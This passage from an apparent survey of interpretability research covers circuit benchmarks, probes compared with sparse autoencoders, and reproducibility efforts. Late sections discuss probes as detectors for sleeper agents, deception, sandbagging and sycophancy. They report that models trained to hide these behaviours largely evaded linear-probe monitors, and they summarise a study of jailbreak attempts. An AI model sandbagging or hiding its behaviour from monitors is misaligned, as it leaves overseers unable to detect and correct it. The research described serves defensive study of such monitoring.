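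Syed and colleagues found that using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest worked better than EAP alone. Later variants use integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points between the two activations. In the first example, the gradients at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 average 1.2, much closer to the real change of 1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. A second-order correction also uses the curvature of L and would give exactly 1 in this example.

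### Sequences stored by magnitude

Attribution patching ranks parts of a model but doesn't show what information they carry. To find that out, researchers mostly used linear probes or rotations to look for directions in the activations. Another paper at the 2024 workshop described networks in which looking for directions can't work.

Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, tested the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks encode concepts as directions and, in its strong form, that they learn only such encodings. The researchers trained gated recurrent networks, a family that includes the LSTM, to read a sequence of tokens and repeat it. They found that the networks could distinguish positions in the sequence by magnitude, storing the token at each position at its own scale.

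For example, suppose a network stores two tokens, each either +1 or −1, in a single number:

h = s₁ + 0.1s₂.

The four possible sequences give h values of −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. A linear probe can read the first token, s₁, from the sign of h. But s₂ is −1 when h is −1.1 or 0.9, and +1 when h is −0.9 or 1.1, so no single threshold separates the two cases. A linear probe for s₂ can be right about at most three of the four sequences, even though h determines s₂. To read s₂, a probe has to work out s₁, subtract it from h and take the sign of the remainder, like peeling an onion.

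Interchange interventions on linear directions have the same problem. Both tokens lie along the same direction, so copying the activation along it from another input replaces both. Csordás and colleagues instead trained interventions that learned the scale for each position (1 and 0.1 in the example) and used it to predict and change single tokens. These interventions allow only a narrow kind of non-linearity, so they are less able to learn the task by themselves than a general multi-layer probe is.

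Linear probes had failed on Othello-GPT because the researchers had chosen the wrong labels. This paper's claim is stronger, because the tokens at different positions don't occupy separate linear subspaces at all, but it is limited to networks trained on one artificial task. The smallest networks learned only the magnitude-based solution, while larger ones had linear representations. The paper is a convincing counterexample to the strong hypothesis, but it doesn't show that linear probes often miss information in large language models.

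### The benchmark

In 2024, circuits researchers still mostly chose their own tasks and measures, which made their methods hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to provide common ones, and presented it at ICML's main conference. Their group included organisers of both workshop series, among them Yonatan Belinkov, Atticus Geiger and Sarah Wiegreffe.

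The benchmark paper describes a benchmark as a claim about what a field should consider important. Its own benchmark rewards methods that locate a mechanism or concept precisely and confirm it by intervention. There are two tracks, one for circuits and one for causal variables, and neither gives credit for a probe's accuracy.

BlackboxNLP used the benchmark for a shared task in 2025, the kind of event its founders had called for after the first workshop. According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), teams had from 14 May to 1 August to submit results, and the organisers scored them on private test data. There were five sets of tasks:

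- IOI, with names and objects in the private test that did not appear in the public data;
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer stated in the question;
- multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a harder set;
- RAVEL, which covers facts about cities, such as the continent Paris is in (only for causal variables).

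The models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark mostly pairs models with tasks they get right at least 75% of the time, so GPT-2 small appears only for IOI. Every input has a fixed counterfactual input that supplies the replacement activations. Shi and colleagues had warned that the choice of replacements could change a circuit's results, and fixing them makes the test the same for every method.

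### Scoring a circuit

For each input, let m be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the answer that would be right for the counterfactual input. The faithfulness of a circuit C is then

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and −4 with everything replaced, since the model then answers the counterfactual input. A circuit with m = 2 has a faithfulness of 6/8, or 0.75.

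Larger circuits tend to score higher, so Mueller and colleagues judged a method by a whole series of circuits. Let C_k be the circuit it finds when it may keep a share k of the edges. The two measures are the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

They approximated these areas using circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. A high CPR means the circuits do the task well. CPR can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that push the full model towards the wrong answer. A low CMD means the circuits behave like the full model, even where it does the task badly, so CMD is closer to the usual meaning of faithfulness.

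Both measures give equal weight to every percentage point of circuit size, so half of the range covers circuits with more than half of the model's edges, even though circuits are attractive mainly because they are small. If one method matches the model with 1% of its edges and another needs 5%, their CMD scores differ by only a few hundredths. A method whose circuits are useless up to 50% of the edges and then improve steadily would have a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

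Mueller and colleagues found that, of the existing methods, a version of EAP with integrated gradients did best on average. This version moves the input gradually from the original to the counterfactual and averages the gradients along the way. Methods that kept or removed whole nodes did badly, probably because keeping a node counts as keeping all of its outgoing edges.

Activation patching did not always beat the EAP methods, which approximate it. The researchers also trained a small model to perform IOI with a known circuit, so they could check each method's ranking of the edges against that circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, activation patching scored 0.28, while the best EAP variant scored 0.81. They suggested that activation patching scored low because it was so slow that they had run it on too few examples. It also tests one edge at a time, which may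 not predict the effect of removing many together, as Mueller had argued in 2024, but this can't explain the gap by itself because the EAP methods also score edges separately.

### The circuit entries

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, according to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Philipp Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their most successful entry averaged the edge scores from three versions of EAP and from edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. They initialised edge pruning with EAP scores.

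Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues improved how edges are chosen after scoring. They recalculated the scores on resampled data and removed edges that seemed helpful in some samples and harmful in others. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with strong positive effects, and used integer linear programming to choose the edges together instead of one by one. Nicolò Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from input to output instead of single edges.

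The table shows results for the three combinations of model and task that Mondorf's and Nikankin's teams both entered. "MC" stands for the multiple-choice questions about colours.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: MC, Qwen | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: MC, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching on edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
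| EAP, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP, gradients averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| Mondorf's team, combined methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Nikankin's team, edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

Mondorf's team had the highest CPR in all three cases. Nikankin's team matched the best existing CMD on IOI. Arad and colleagues saw no clear winner, because the best method depended on the measure. The improvements in CMD are tiny, and the multiple-choice result is based on just 50 questions.

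The two scores can't come from the same circuits. If the faithfulness of a series of circuits averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 must be at least 1.43, but the same method's CMD is 0.03. Presumably the researchers ranked edges by their positive effects for CPR and by the size of their effects, positive or negative, for CMD. The circuits with the highest CPR therefore exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer and are a poor guide to how the model normally behaves.

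The results were more mixed than Arad and colleagues suggested when they wrote that all of the entries were better than or comparable to the strongest baselines. Brunello's method did well on IOI with GPT-2 (a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24) but badly with Qwen (0.57 and 0.35). Only Nikankin's team entered results for Gemma and Llama, covering six combinations of model and task. The team beat the best existing method on two of these by CPR and on one by CMD. On multiple choice with Llama, its CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain EAP.

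Four of the seven members of Nikankin's team had helped create the benchmark, and two of them, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, also helped organise the shared task. The private test data limited any advantage this gave them. Nobody compared how long the methods took to run, although speed was the original reason for using attribution patching.

### SAEs, neurons and supervised directions

In the other track, teams had to locate a given causal variable in the model's activations. They submitted an invertible map from the activation to a new set of features, along with a list of the features that should hold the variable. The organisers then ran interchange interventions and counted how often the model's output matched the algorithm's prediction.

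For addition, one variable was the carry from the ones column. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1, while in 30 + 47 it is 0. If a method has found the right features, copying them from the second sum to the first should change the model's answer to 17 + 25 from 42 to 32.

Mueller and colleagues tested five existing approaches. The simplest copied the whole activation. Three others each trained a mask to select the most useful features of one type, either neurons (the activation's own entries), principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or SAE features. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), trained the directions so that swaps had the predicted effect.

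The table shows accuracies for Llama, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The last two rows are the shared task entries, both submitted by Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, the only team in this track.

| Method | City's continent | City's country | City's language | Position of answer | Answer letter | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53% (62%) | 47% (53%) | 47% (57%) | 46% (68%) | 77% (100%) | 35% (45%) |
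| Neurons | 68% (80%) | 53% (59%) | 58% (64%) | 66% (73%) | 86% (100%) | 47% (58%) |
| Principal components | 62% (74%) | 48% (54%) | 53% (57%) | 53% (74%) | 65% (99%) | 37% (56%) |
| SAE features | 64% (72%) | 50% (57%) | 55% (57%) | 58% (65%) | 80% (99%) | 38% (55%) |
| DAS | 75% (83%) | 58% (64%) | 63% (70%) | 77% (91%) | 94% (100%) | 54% (65%) |
| DAS with tanh | 84% (89%) | 70% (79%) | 72% (79%) | – | – | 53% (65%) |
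| DAS with a small network | 83% (89%) | 70% (78%) | 72% (79%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (100%) | – |

Averaged over layers, SAE features did worse than neurons in all 16 comparisons on Gemma and Llama. In the best layer, they did better in three of the 16, by one percentage point each. Mueller and colleagues concluded that SAE features were no better than neurons for locating known variables.

DAS had an advantage over both because researchers trained its directions on the variable they wanted to find. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer, since both used the same kind of mask. Its result agrees with the board-game results from the ICML workshop, where linear probes had beaten SAEs at detecting known facts. However, this comparison used SAEs that other researchers had released, so SAEs trained for these tasks might do better.

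A method can score high without isolating a variable. Copying the whole activation reached 100% for the answer letter in its best layer, possibly because the activation in a late layer already contains the final answer. Answer position is a harder test because the method has to change the position without simply copying the letter.

No method clearly located the carry. On Gemma, the results were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggested that the models might not compute a carry at all, or might store it non-linearly, as in the networks that Csordás and colleagues had studied. Low scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The results may have been better on Llama than on Gemma because Llama encodes a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma uses a separate token for each digit.

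Hirlimann's team tried to improve DAS by adding non-linear steps to its training. One version passed the features x through a small network,

x̂ = tanh(W_d GeLU(W_u x)),

where GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The simpler version used only tanh. Both raised the average for a city's country from 58% to 70%, but gains on multiple choice were at most four points, and the simpler version did not improve on DAS for the carry. The small network was hardly ever better than tanh alone, so its extra flexibility probably wasn't the main reason for the gains. Some of them may have come from better tuning, because Mueller and colleagues had not searched thoroughly for the best settings for DAS.

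Arad and colleagues warned that flexible maps can find variables the model doesn't contain, as Sutter and colleagues had shown. They compared this with the old problem of probes that memorise. They reported that the small network was used only during training, which may reduce the risk, but still asked for more controls. One such control would be to run the same method on a model with random weights, much as Zhang and Bowman had used an untrained LSTM in 2018.

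### What the titles show

The titles in BlackboxNLP's proceedings give a rough idea of how the workshop's vocabulary changed. The totals below come from a new count, not published statistics, and cover three volumes: *Proceedings of the 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2018), *Proceedings of the Third BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2020) and *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025).

The count covers every paper in each volume and is based only on titles, including subtitles. A title belongs to the probing group if it contains "probe", "probing" or "diagnostic classifier". It belongs to the causal group if it mentions circuits, causality, interventions, mechanisms or sparse autoencoders, or uses a related form such as "mechanistic".

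| Year | Titles | Probing group | Causal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020 | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 32 | 0 | 10 |

The 2018 papers with probing titles are *Under the Hood*, which has "Diagnostic Classifiers" in its subtitle, and *Probing sentence embeddings for structure-dependent tense*. The 2020 papers are *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models* and one by Marius Mosbach and colleagues whose title begins *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-Level Probing*. A 2025 paper about Chinese classifiers doesn't count as a probing paper, because Chinese classifiers are a type of word used with nouns.

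The ten causal titles, all from 2025, are listed here in shortened form.

| Title | Words that put it in the causal group |
|---|---|
| *CE-Bench* | Sparse Autoencoders |
| *PrivacyScalpel* | Intervention, Sparse Autoencoders |
| *Circuit-Tracer* | Circuit, Circuits |
| *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* | Mechanistic |
| *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?* | Intervention |
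| *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* | Mechanisms |
| *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection* | Circuit |
| *IPE* | Circuit |
| *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* | Circuit |
| *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* | Circuits, Causal |

The last four came from the shared task, so the organisers' choice of topic accounts for part of the increase. Without them, six of 28 titles are in the causal group. Three volumes are too few to tell when the change happened, and the 2018 volume includes 23 contributions of only three or four pages.

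Many papers that use probing don't mention it in their titles. Three more abstracts from 2018 mention probes or diagnostic classifiers, including the one for the study of Basque. Some work on interventions is also hard to identify by title. The 2020 paper by Geiger, Richardson and Potts uses early interchange interventions but isn't in either group.

At least four abstracts from 2025 describe some form of probing, usually as one step in a larger study. *PrivacyScalpel* used probing to find the layers that contained personal information, then suppressed SAE features there, which reportedly reduced leaks of email addresses from 5.15% to zero. Another team trained a linear classifier to recognise the numerical patterns that help a model add, then used it to rank neurons. They could control the ones digit of the answer more than 80% of the time by changing the top 50 neurons. *The Lookahead Limitation*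 used probing experiments to argue that language models look only one digit ahead when they add, which might help explain the weak results for the carry.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, a paper in the causal group, is largely a probing study. Nathalie Kirch and colleagues collected 10,800 attempts to get round models' safety training, covering 35 types of attack, and trained linear and non-linear probes to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes were accurate on the types of attack they were trained on but did not transfer reliably to others.

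Kirch and colleagues then used the probes to change the activations, and the non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects. They concluded that the models encode the relevant features non-linearly. The result fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. Interventions through a non-linear probe had also worked well on Othello-GPT, even though a linear probe could read the same board once researchers changed the labels.

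BlackboxNLP continued to ask for probing papers. Its 2025 call listed probing methods for testing whether models "have acquired or represent certain linguistic properties", directly after items on mechanistic interpretability and on scaling analysis to large models. This wording covers only whether a property is present, not whether the model uses it. The call didn't require control tasks or interventions, so a carefully controlled probe of a linguistic property was still in scope, although it could not have been scored in that year's shared task.

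## 2025–2026: probes as baselines and detectors, and checks on published results

The second mechanistic interpretability workshop took place at NeurIPS in December 2025 and attracted more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third workshop. The 2025 workshop's call for papers suited plain probes better than BlackboxNLP's shared task did that year, because the shared task gave no credit for a probe's accuracy. By then, probes also had a practical use in detecting unwanted behaviour in language models.

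### What the NeurIPS workshop asked for

In 2024 the organisers preferred techniques that intervene on the model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) had a broader criterion, requiring authors to argue convincingly that their work furthered the field, meaning that it improved our ability to "use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". A probing paper can meet this criterion without an intervention if it explains what the probe adds.

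The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), sent just before the deadline, described the workshop's scope as expanded and invited replications, critiques, datasets and educational materials. Some of this was a change of emphasis, since the 2024 call had already welcomed software, tutorials and negative results. The rule on limitations was stricter. The organisers would accept inconclusive work that documented its weaknesses, but not papers that "downplay or omit significant limitations". They also said reviewers would consider reproducibility, and urged authors to release their code, models and data.

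Enforcing the rule on limitations depends on reviewers who know the methods well enough to recognise what a paper has left out. The twelve organisers listed by NeurIPS had experience with such problems. Julius Adebayo, for example, was the first author of a 2018 paper on sanity checks for saliency maps, and Fazl Barez co-wrote one of the workshop's papers on probes. That paper, *Context Matters* (Agarwal, Navani and Barez, 2025), examined how well linear probes and steering generalise across scenarios. Steering means changing a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction.

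### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The 2024 organisers had asked for fair comparisons between new methods and linear probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a large comparison of this kind. It appeared at ICML's main conference, although its senior author, Neel Nanda, helped organise both workshops.

Researchers had usually judged SAEs by indirect measures, such as how closely they rebuild a model's activations, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. Kantamneni and colleagues argued that if SAEs help people understand networks, they should also improve results on some practical task that is hard to fake. They chose probing because, if an SAE's features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need fewer examples and be less affected by bad ones.

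Both sides of this comparison used the same labels, so it was more even than the board-game comparison at the 2024 workshop, where the linear probes had learned from labels but the SAEs had not.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets and trained probes to answer a yes-or-no question on each, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page, whether a place in New York was in Manhattan, or whether an athlete played basketball. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activation at the last token. They repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

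The largest SAEs had about a million features, but the researchers expected only a small number of them to encode any one concept. They therefore began by choosing the features that best separated the two classes. With f_i as the strength of feature i, they computed

|average of f_i over "yes" examples − average of f_i over "no" examples|

and kept the k features with the largest differences, usually with k = 16 or k = 128. They then trained a linear probe on those features alone.

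Five competing methods used the original activations. They were logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on the activations' principal components, a nearest-neighbour method (which classifies an example using the labels of the most similar training examples), a set of decision trees, and a multi-layer network. The researchers scored every probe by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

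The best test score among many methods tends to overstate how well that method performs. If ten methods all have a true AUC of 0.80, and the test adds independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the ten will score about 0.83 on average. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used separate validation data to pick one method for each dataset from a "quiver" of methods, then compared the test scores with and without SAE probes in the quiver.

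This procedure fails when the validation data differ from the test data. The experiments with wrong labels and shifted test data compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | Slightly lower AUC with SAE probes in the quiver |
| Little data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
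| Unbalanced classes | "Yes" for 5% to 95% of examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
| Shifted test data | Language, names or style of the test examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

The practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets under standard conditions and for as many as 40 under harder ones, but her average score did not improve. The result with little data is probably the most damaging for SAEs, because a ready-made set of concepts should have helped most there. The baselines had the advantage of five types of method against one, but an SAE probe could still have raised the practitioner's score by succeeding on just some of the datasets where the other methods were weak.

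One task with shifted data gave a clue to what was going wrong. The probes had to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase at all. It tracked the English expression more closely than the concept suggested by its description, "mentions of living rooms".

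Kantamneni and colleagues also considered whether the probes relied on irrelevant features. They asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight features by relevance based on written descriptions of them, then removed the lower-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the probes' losses on the shifted data.

### Where SAEs seemed to help

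Because SAE features come with descriptions, a researcher can see what a probe relies on. In a dataset of human and AI-generated texts, one of the best features for telling the two apart responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a probe for AI writing could do well just by detecting the last character. The SAE was not essential to this discovery, because the ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when Kantamneni and colleagues ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

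SAEs did better on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Judged by a majority vote of three language models, a quarter of the labels in a sample were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE feature matched the vote considerably more often than the ordinary probe did. But the two had about the same accuracy on all the sentences, so the feature must have done somewhat worse on the correctly labelled ones.

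Trenton Bricken and others had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes over probes on raw activations on one dataset, using activations from every token instead of only the last. They took the maximum of each SAE feature over the whole text, and did the same for each entry of the raw activations. The maximum suits an SAE feature, which is usually zero and rises where its concept appears. An entry of a raw activation rarely has a clear meaning, so its maximum is of little use to a probe.

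Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 datasets and added a stronger baseline:

score = Σ_t α_t (v · h_t)

α_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

Here h_t is the activation at token t. The probe learns a vector q that sets how much each token counts and a vector v that converts the activations into an answer. The calculation is much like that of an attention head in BERT. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the competing probes on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the competing probes could also use the whole text, so most of the apparent gain came from the SAE probes having access to more of the text.

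The paper is good evidence that SAEs don't usually make better classifiers than simpler methods, but weaker evidence about their other uses. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that probing is only an indirect measure, and that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might improve probing only slightly. Of the eight SAE designs they tested, the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

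*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared at ICML's main conference, compared SAEs on a wider set of tests and found that gains on the usual indirect measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites the results on probing as one sign that linear methods are surprisingly effective. It argues that they work because the architecture of language models favours information that a linear probe can read.

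### Probes as detectors

*Understanding AI from the Inside* counts probes among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability and lists detecting latent behaviours as one of their uses. The review cites work on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Detection also featured at workshops outside the two series. The programme of an interpretability workshop at ICML in 2025 includes a talk by Alex McKenzie on using probes to detect high-stakes interactions. The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability accepted a poster that year on benchmarking probes for deception. Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the poster, also helped organise the NeurIPS workshop.

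Probes are appealing partly because they take little compute. If an activation has 4,000 entries, a linear probe for a yes-or-no question needs about 4,000 multiplications per token. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion to process the same token, so the probe adds almost no computation. An SAE with 131,000 features would need about 500 million multiplications just to compute the feature strengths.

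A researcher who uses a probe as a detector has to show that it works on new cases, including cases unlike those in its training data. A probe that has learned a shortcut, such as checking for a full stop, may fail on cases where the shortcut doesn't work. The researcher doesn't have to show that the network uses the information the probe finds, because a detector can work well even when it doesn't, as with number in the toy network.

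*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2025), a preprint by Gerard Boxo and others, investigated one such shortcut, and BlackboxNLP later cited it as a reason for closer checks. The researchers used probes to monitor language models for sandbagging (deliberately performing below their ability), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In many test cases, the text itself reveals the behaviour, for instance because the instructions ask for it or the model mentions it in its written reasoning. Filtering out this text lowered the probes' AUC by 0.10 to 0.30, depending on the setting.

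They also trained models to show a behaviour without ever describing it. On these models, the probes' AUC was 0.57 for both bias and sandbagging, not much better than guessing, compared with 0.74 for bias and 0.94 for sandbagging in the ordinary, unfiltered tests. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with filtered text because the model had changed as well as the evidence, and a probe trained on one model's activations might do worse on a retrained version for reasons unrelated to the text. Still, the two results together suggest that many of the probes' successes came from evidence that a person could also have found by reading the text.

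A detector therefore needs a baseline that reads only the text, much as Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with plain word vectors. AUC can also make a detector look more useful than it is in practice. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 90% of the harmful replies and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

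Leask and Al Moubayed noted that linear probes can exploit spurious correlations and lack selectivity despite looking simple, and they developed a way to take a probe apart. They rewrote its direction w as a weighted sum of a few activations, sometimes as few as ten, without making it worse at its task:

w = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a₁₀h₁₀

For a new activation h, the probe's score is then

w · h = a₁(h₁ · h) + a₂(h₂ · h) + … + a₁₀(h₁₀ · h),

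apart from a constant. In effect, the probe compares each new case with ten examples. If those examples come from known texts, a researcher can read them and look for a shortcut they share.

### Reading a property and changing it

Researchers who find a good probe often reuse its direction to steer the model, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested whether the best direction for probing is also the best for steering. It compared a family of directions, including the difference between the average activations of two classes. In all three models tested, the best steering direction was closer to this difference than the best probing direction was. In a test across layers for truthfulness and sentiment, the same was true for 59 of 60 combinations.

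A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two entries,

h = (s + n, n),

where s is +1 or −1 depending on the property of interest, and n is unrelated and varies from text to text. The best probe direction is (1, −1), because w · h = s + n − n = s, which removes n completely. But the average activations for s = +1 and s = −1 differ by (2, 0). Adding (2, 0) to an activation with s = −1 gives exactly the activation it would have had with s = +1. Adding (1, −1) would also flip the probe's answer, but it would change the second entry, which has nothing to do with the property.

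The study covered only three concepts, and its main analyses used one layer per model. The difference between averages was not always the best direction for steering either. The study makes the modest, well-supported recommendation that researchers check how well a probe's direction steers before they rely on it.

Researchers often assign a role to an attention head if removing it harms a behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring its activation repairs the damage. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether copying such an activation into a different prompt would also transfer the computation. He studied five kinds of single-step computation in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and ran the full test on about eight of the 15 combinations. None showed a clean transfer. Copying the activations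 either did very little or had broad effects that were not specific to the computation. The result shows that a head can meet all three criteria without holding the computation in a form that works in other prompts. The head may still contribute to the computation, since one that also depends on other parts of the model might fail this test.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the programme of the third mechanistic interpretability workshop, at ICML 2026 in Seoul, around a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. The debate is partly about what should count as success. Broadly, pragmatic researchers judge a method by whether it helps with a concrete task, while ambitious ones want to reverse engineer networks.

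The comparison of SAEs and probes by Kantamneni and colleagues is a good example of a pragmatic test. They tested whether using SAE features would give a practitioner better results, not whether the features were the model's true concepts. This kind of question has a clear answer, and researchers can't easily fool themselves with a plausible story. By this standard, a probe that reliably detects harmful replies would be a success even if nobody knew why it worked.

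The study of three-digit addition at the 2024 workshop comes closer to the ambitious standard because it traced a network's mistakes to a specific flaw in its algorithm. An explanation like this can let researchers predict what a network will do on untested inputs. They can't do that from a detector's test score, as the drop in AUC on models that never mention their own behaviour illustrates.

Researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability have no agreed way to tell when they have succeeded. Several different circuits may match a model's behaviour equally well, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can fit almost any algorithm to a network. Pragmatic tests are also imperfect, because a method that fails on today's tasks can still contribute to an explanation that proves useful later. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much an explanation is worth before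 anyone can use it, and whether researchers can recognise a correct one without a practical test.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited new methods, tools, applications, evaluations and theory. It accepted work at any stage, including papers then under review at NeurIPS.

### Reproducibility at BlackboxNLP 2026

The organisers of the ninth BlackboxNLP, scheduled for late October 2026 in Budapest, made the reliability of earlier findings a theme of its own. The call for papers introduced a special track for papers of up to six pages that reproduce established results. The organisers particularly wanted effect sizes, tests on other datasets and models, and controls such as random baselines. The call still listed "testing if interpretable information can be decoded from internal representations", a description of probing that had changed little since 2018.

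The organisers gave two reasons for checking published results. Popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and some findings may hold only for the dataset or model in the original study. Zhang and Bowman had raised the first problem for probes at the first BlackboxNLP in 2018, using an untrained LSTM. By 2026 the organisers applied it to SAEs and causal analysis too.

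Their main source for this was *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Maxime Méloux and others. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs, because a scan involves thousands of comparisons and some will look significant by chance. Méloux and colleagues recommended treating an explanation as a statistical claim, stating its uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. Shi and colleagues had done something similar for circuits in 2024.

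Alongside the special track, BlackboxNLP ran a Reproducibility Challenge, with submissions due at the end of July. Participants chose a recent paper and could check it in four ways:

- strengthen its baselines, including trivial ones, or tune them more carefully;
- remove parts of its method one at a time to find out which parts produce the reported gains;
- try the method on other models and tasks;
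- evaluate the results with different measures, or ask people whether the method is useful in practice.

Kantamneni and colleagues had shown how much the first check can matter. When they used a better baseline, the success rate of SAE probes fell by more than half. The third check would have revealed that the SAE feature for "living room" responded to the phrase only in English.

The organisers said they wanted to enrich earlier work, not question its validity, and that they welcomed negative results. As an encouraging example, they cited a 2025 paper by Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, all workshop organisers, which found that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features. The paper appeared at EMNLP's main conference, but the organisers recognised that most work of this kind is too narrow for such a venue and difficult to publish.

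According to BlackboxNLP, special-track papers go through double-blind review, and accepted papers from every track get a place at the workshop. The instructions for final versions also treat special-track papers as archival. A student who checks someone else's result can therefore get a formal publication, even if the result turns out to be correct.

### A proposal for continuous review

In the position paper *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) called for a new reviewing system to complement ordinary peer review. They began with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performed the same task. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared directly because of the methods they used. Lan and colleagues worried that someone deciding whether to trust a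 medical system, for example, could not have known which study to believe.

They proposed an online platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms, negative results and other findings too small for a paper. At the time, much of this information was in forum posts, chat groups and private messages, where it was easy to miss or lose. Researchers would gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depended on, so that if one failed, readers could see which claims were in doubt.

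Lan and colleagues included some early guidelines for particular methods.

| Method | Common mistake | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Treating correlation as causation | Follow the probe with an intervention |
| Activation patching | Relying on one choice of altered input | Try several kinds and report how the results vary |
| Sparse autoencoders | Overlooking cases in which a feature fails to respond | Measure recall and test the failures by intervention |
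| Steering | Assuming that it works on unfamiliar inputs | Test it on varied benchmarks |

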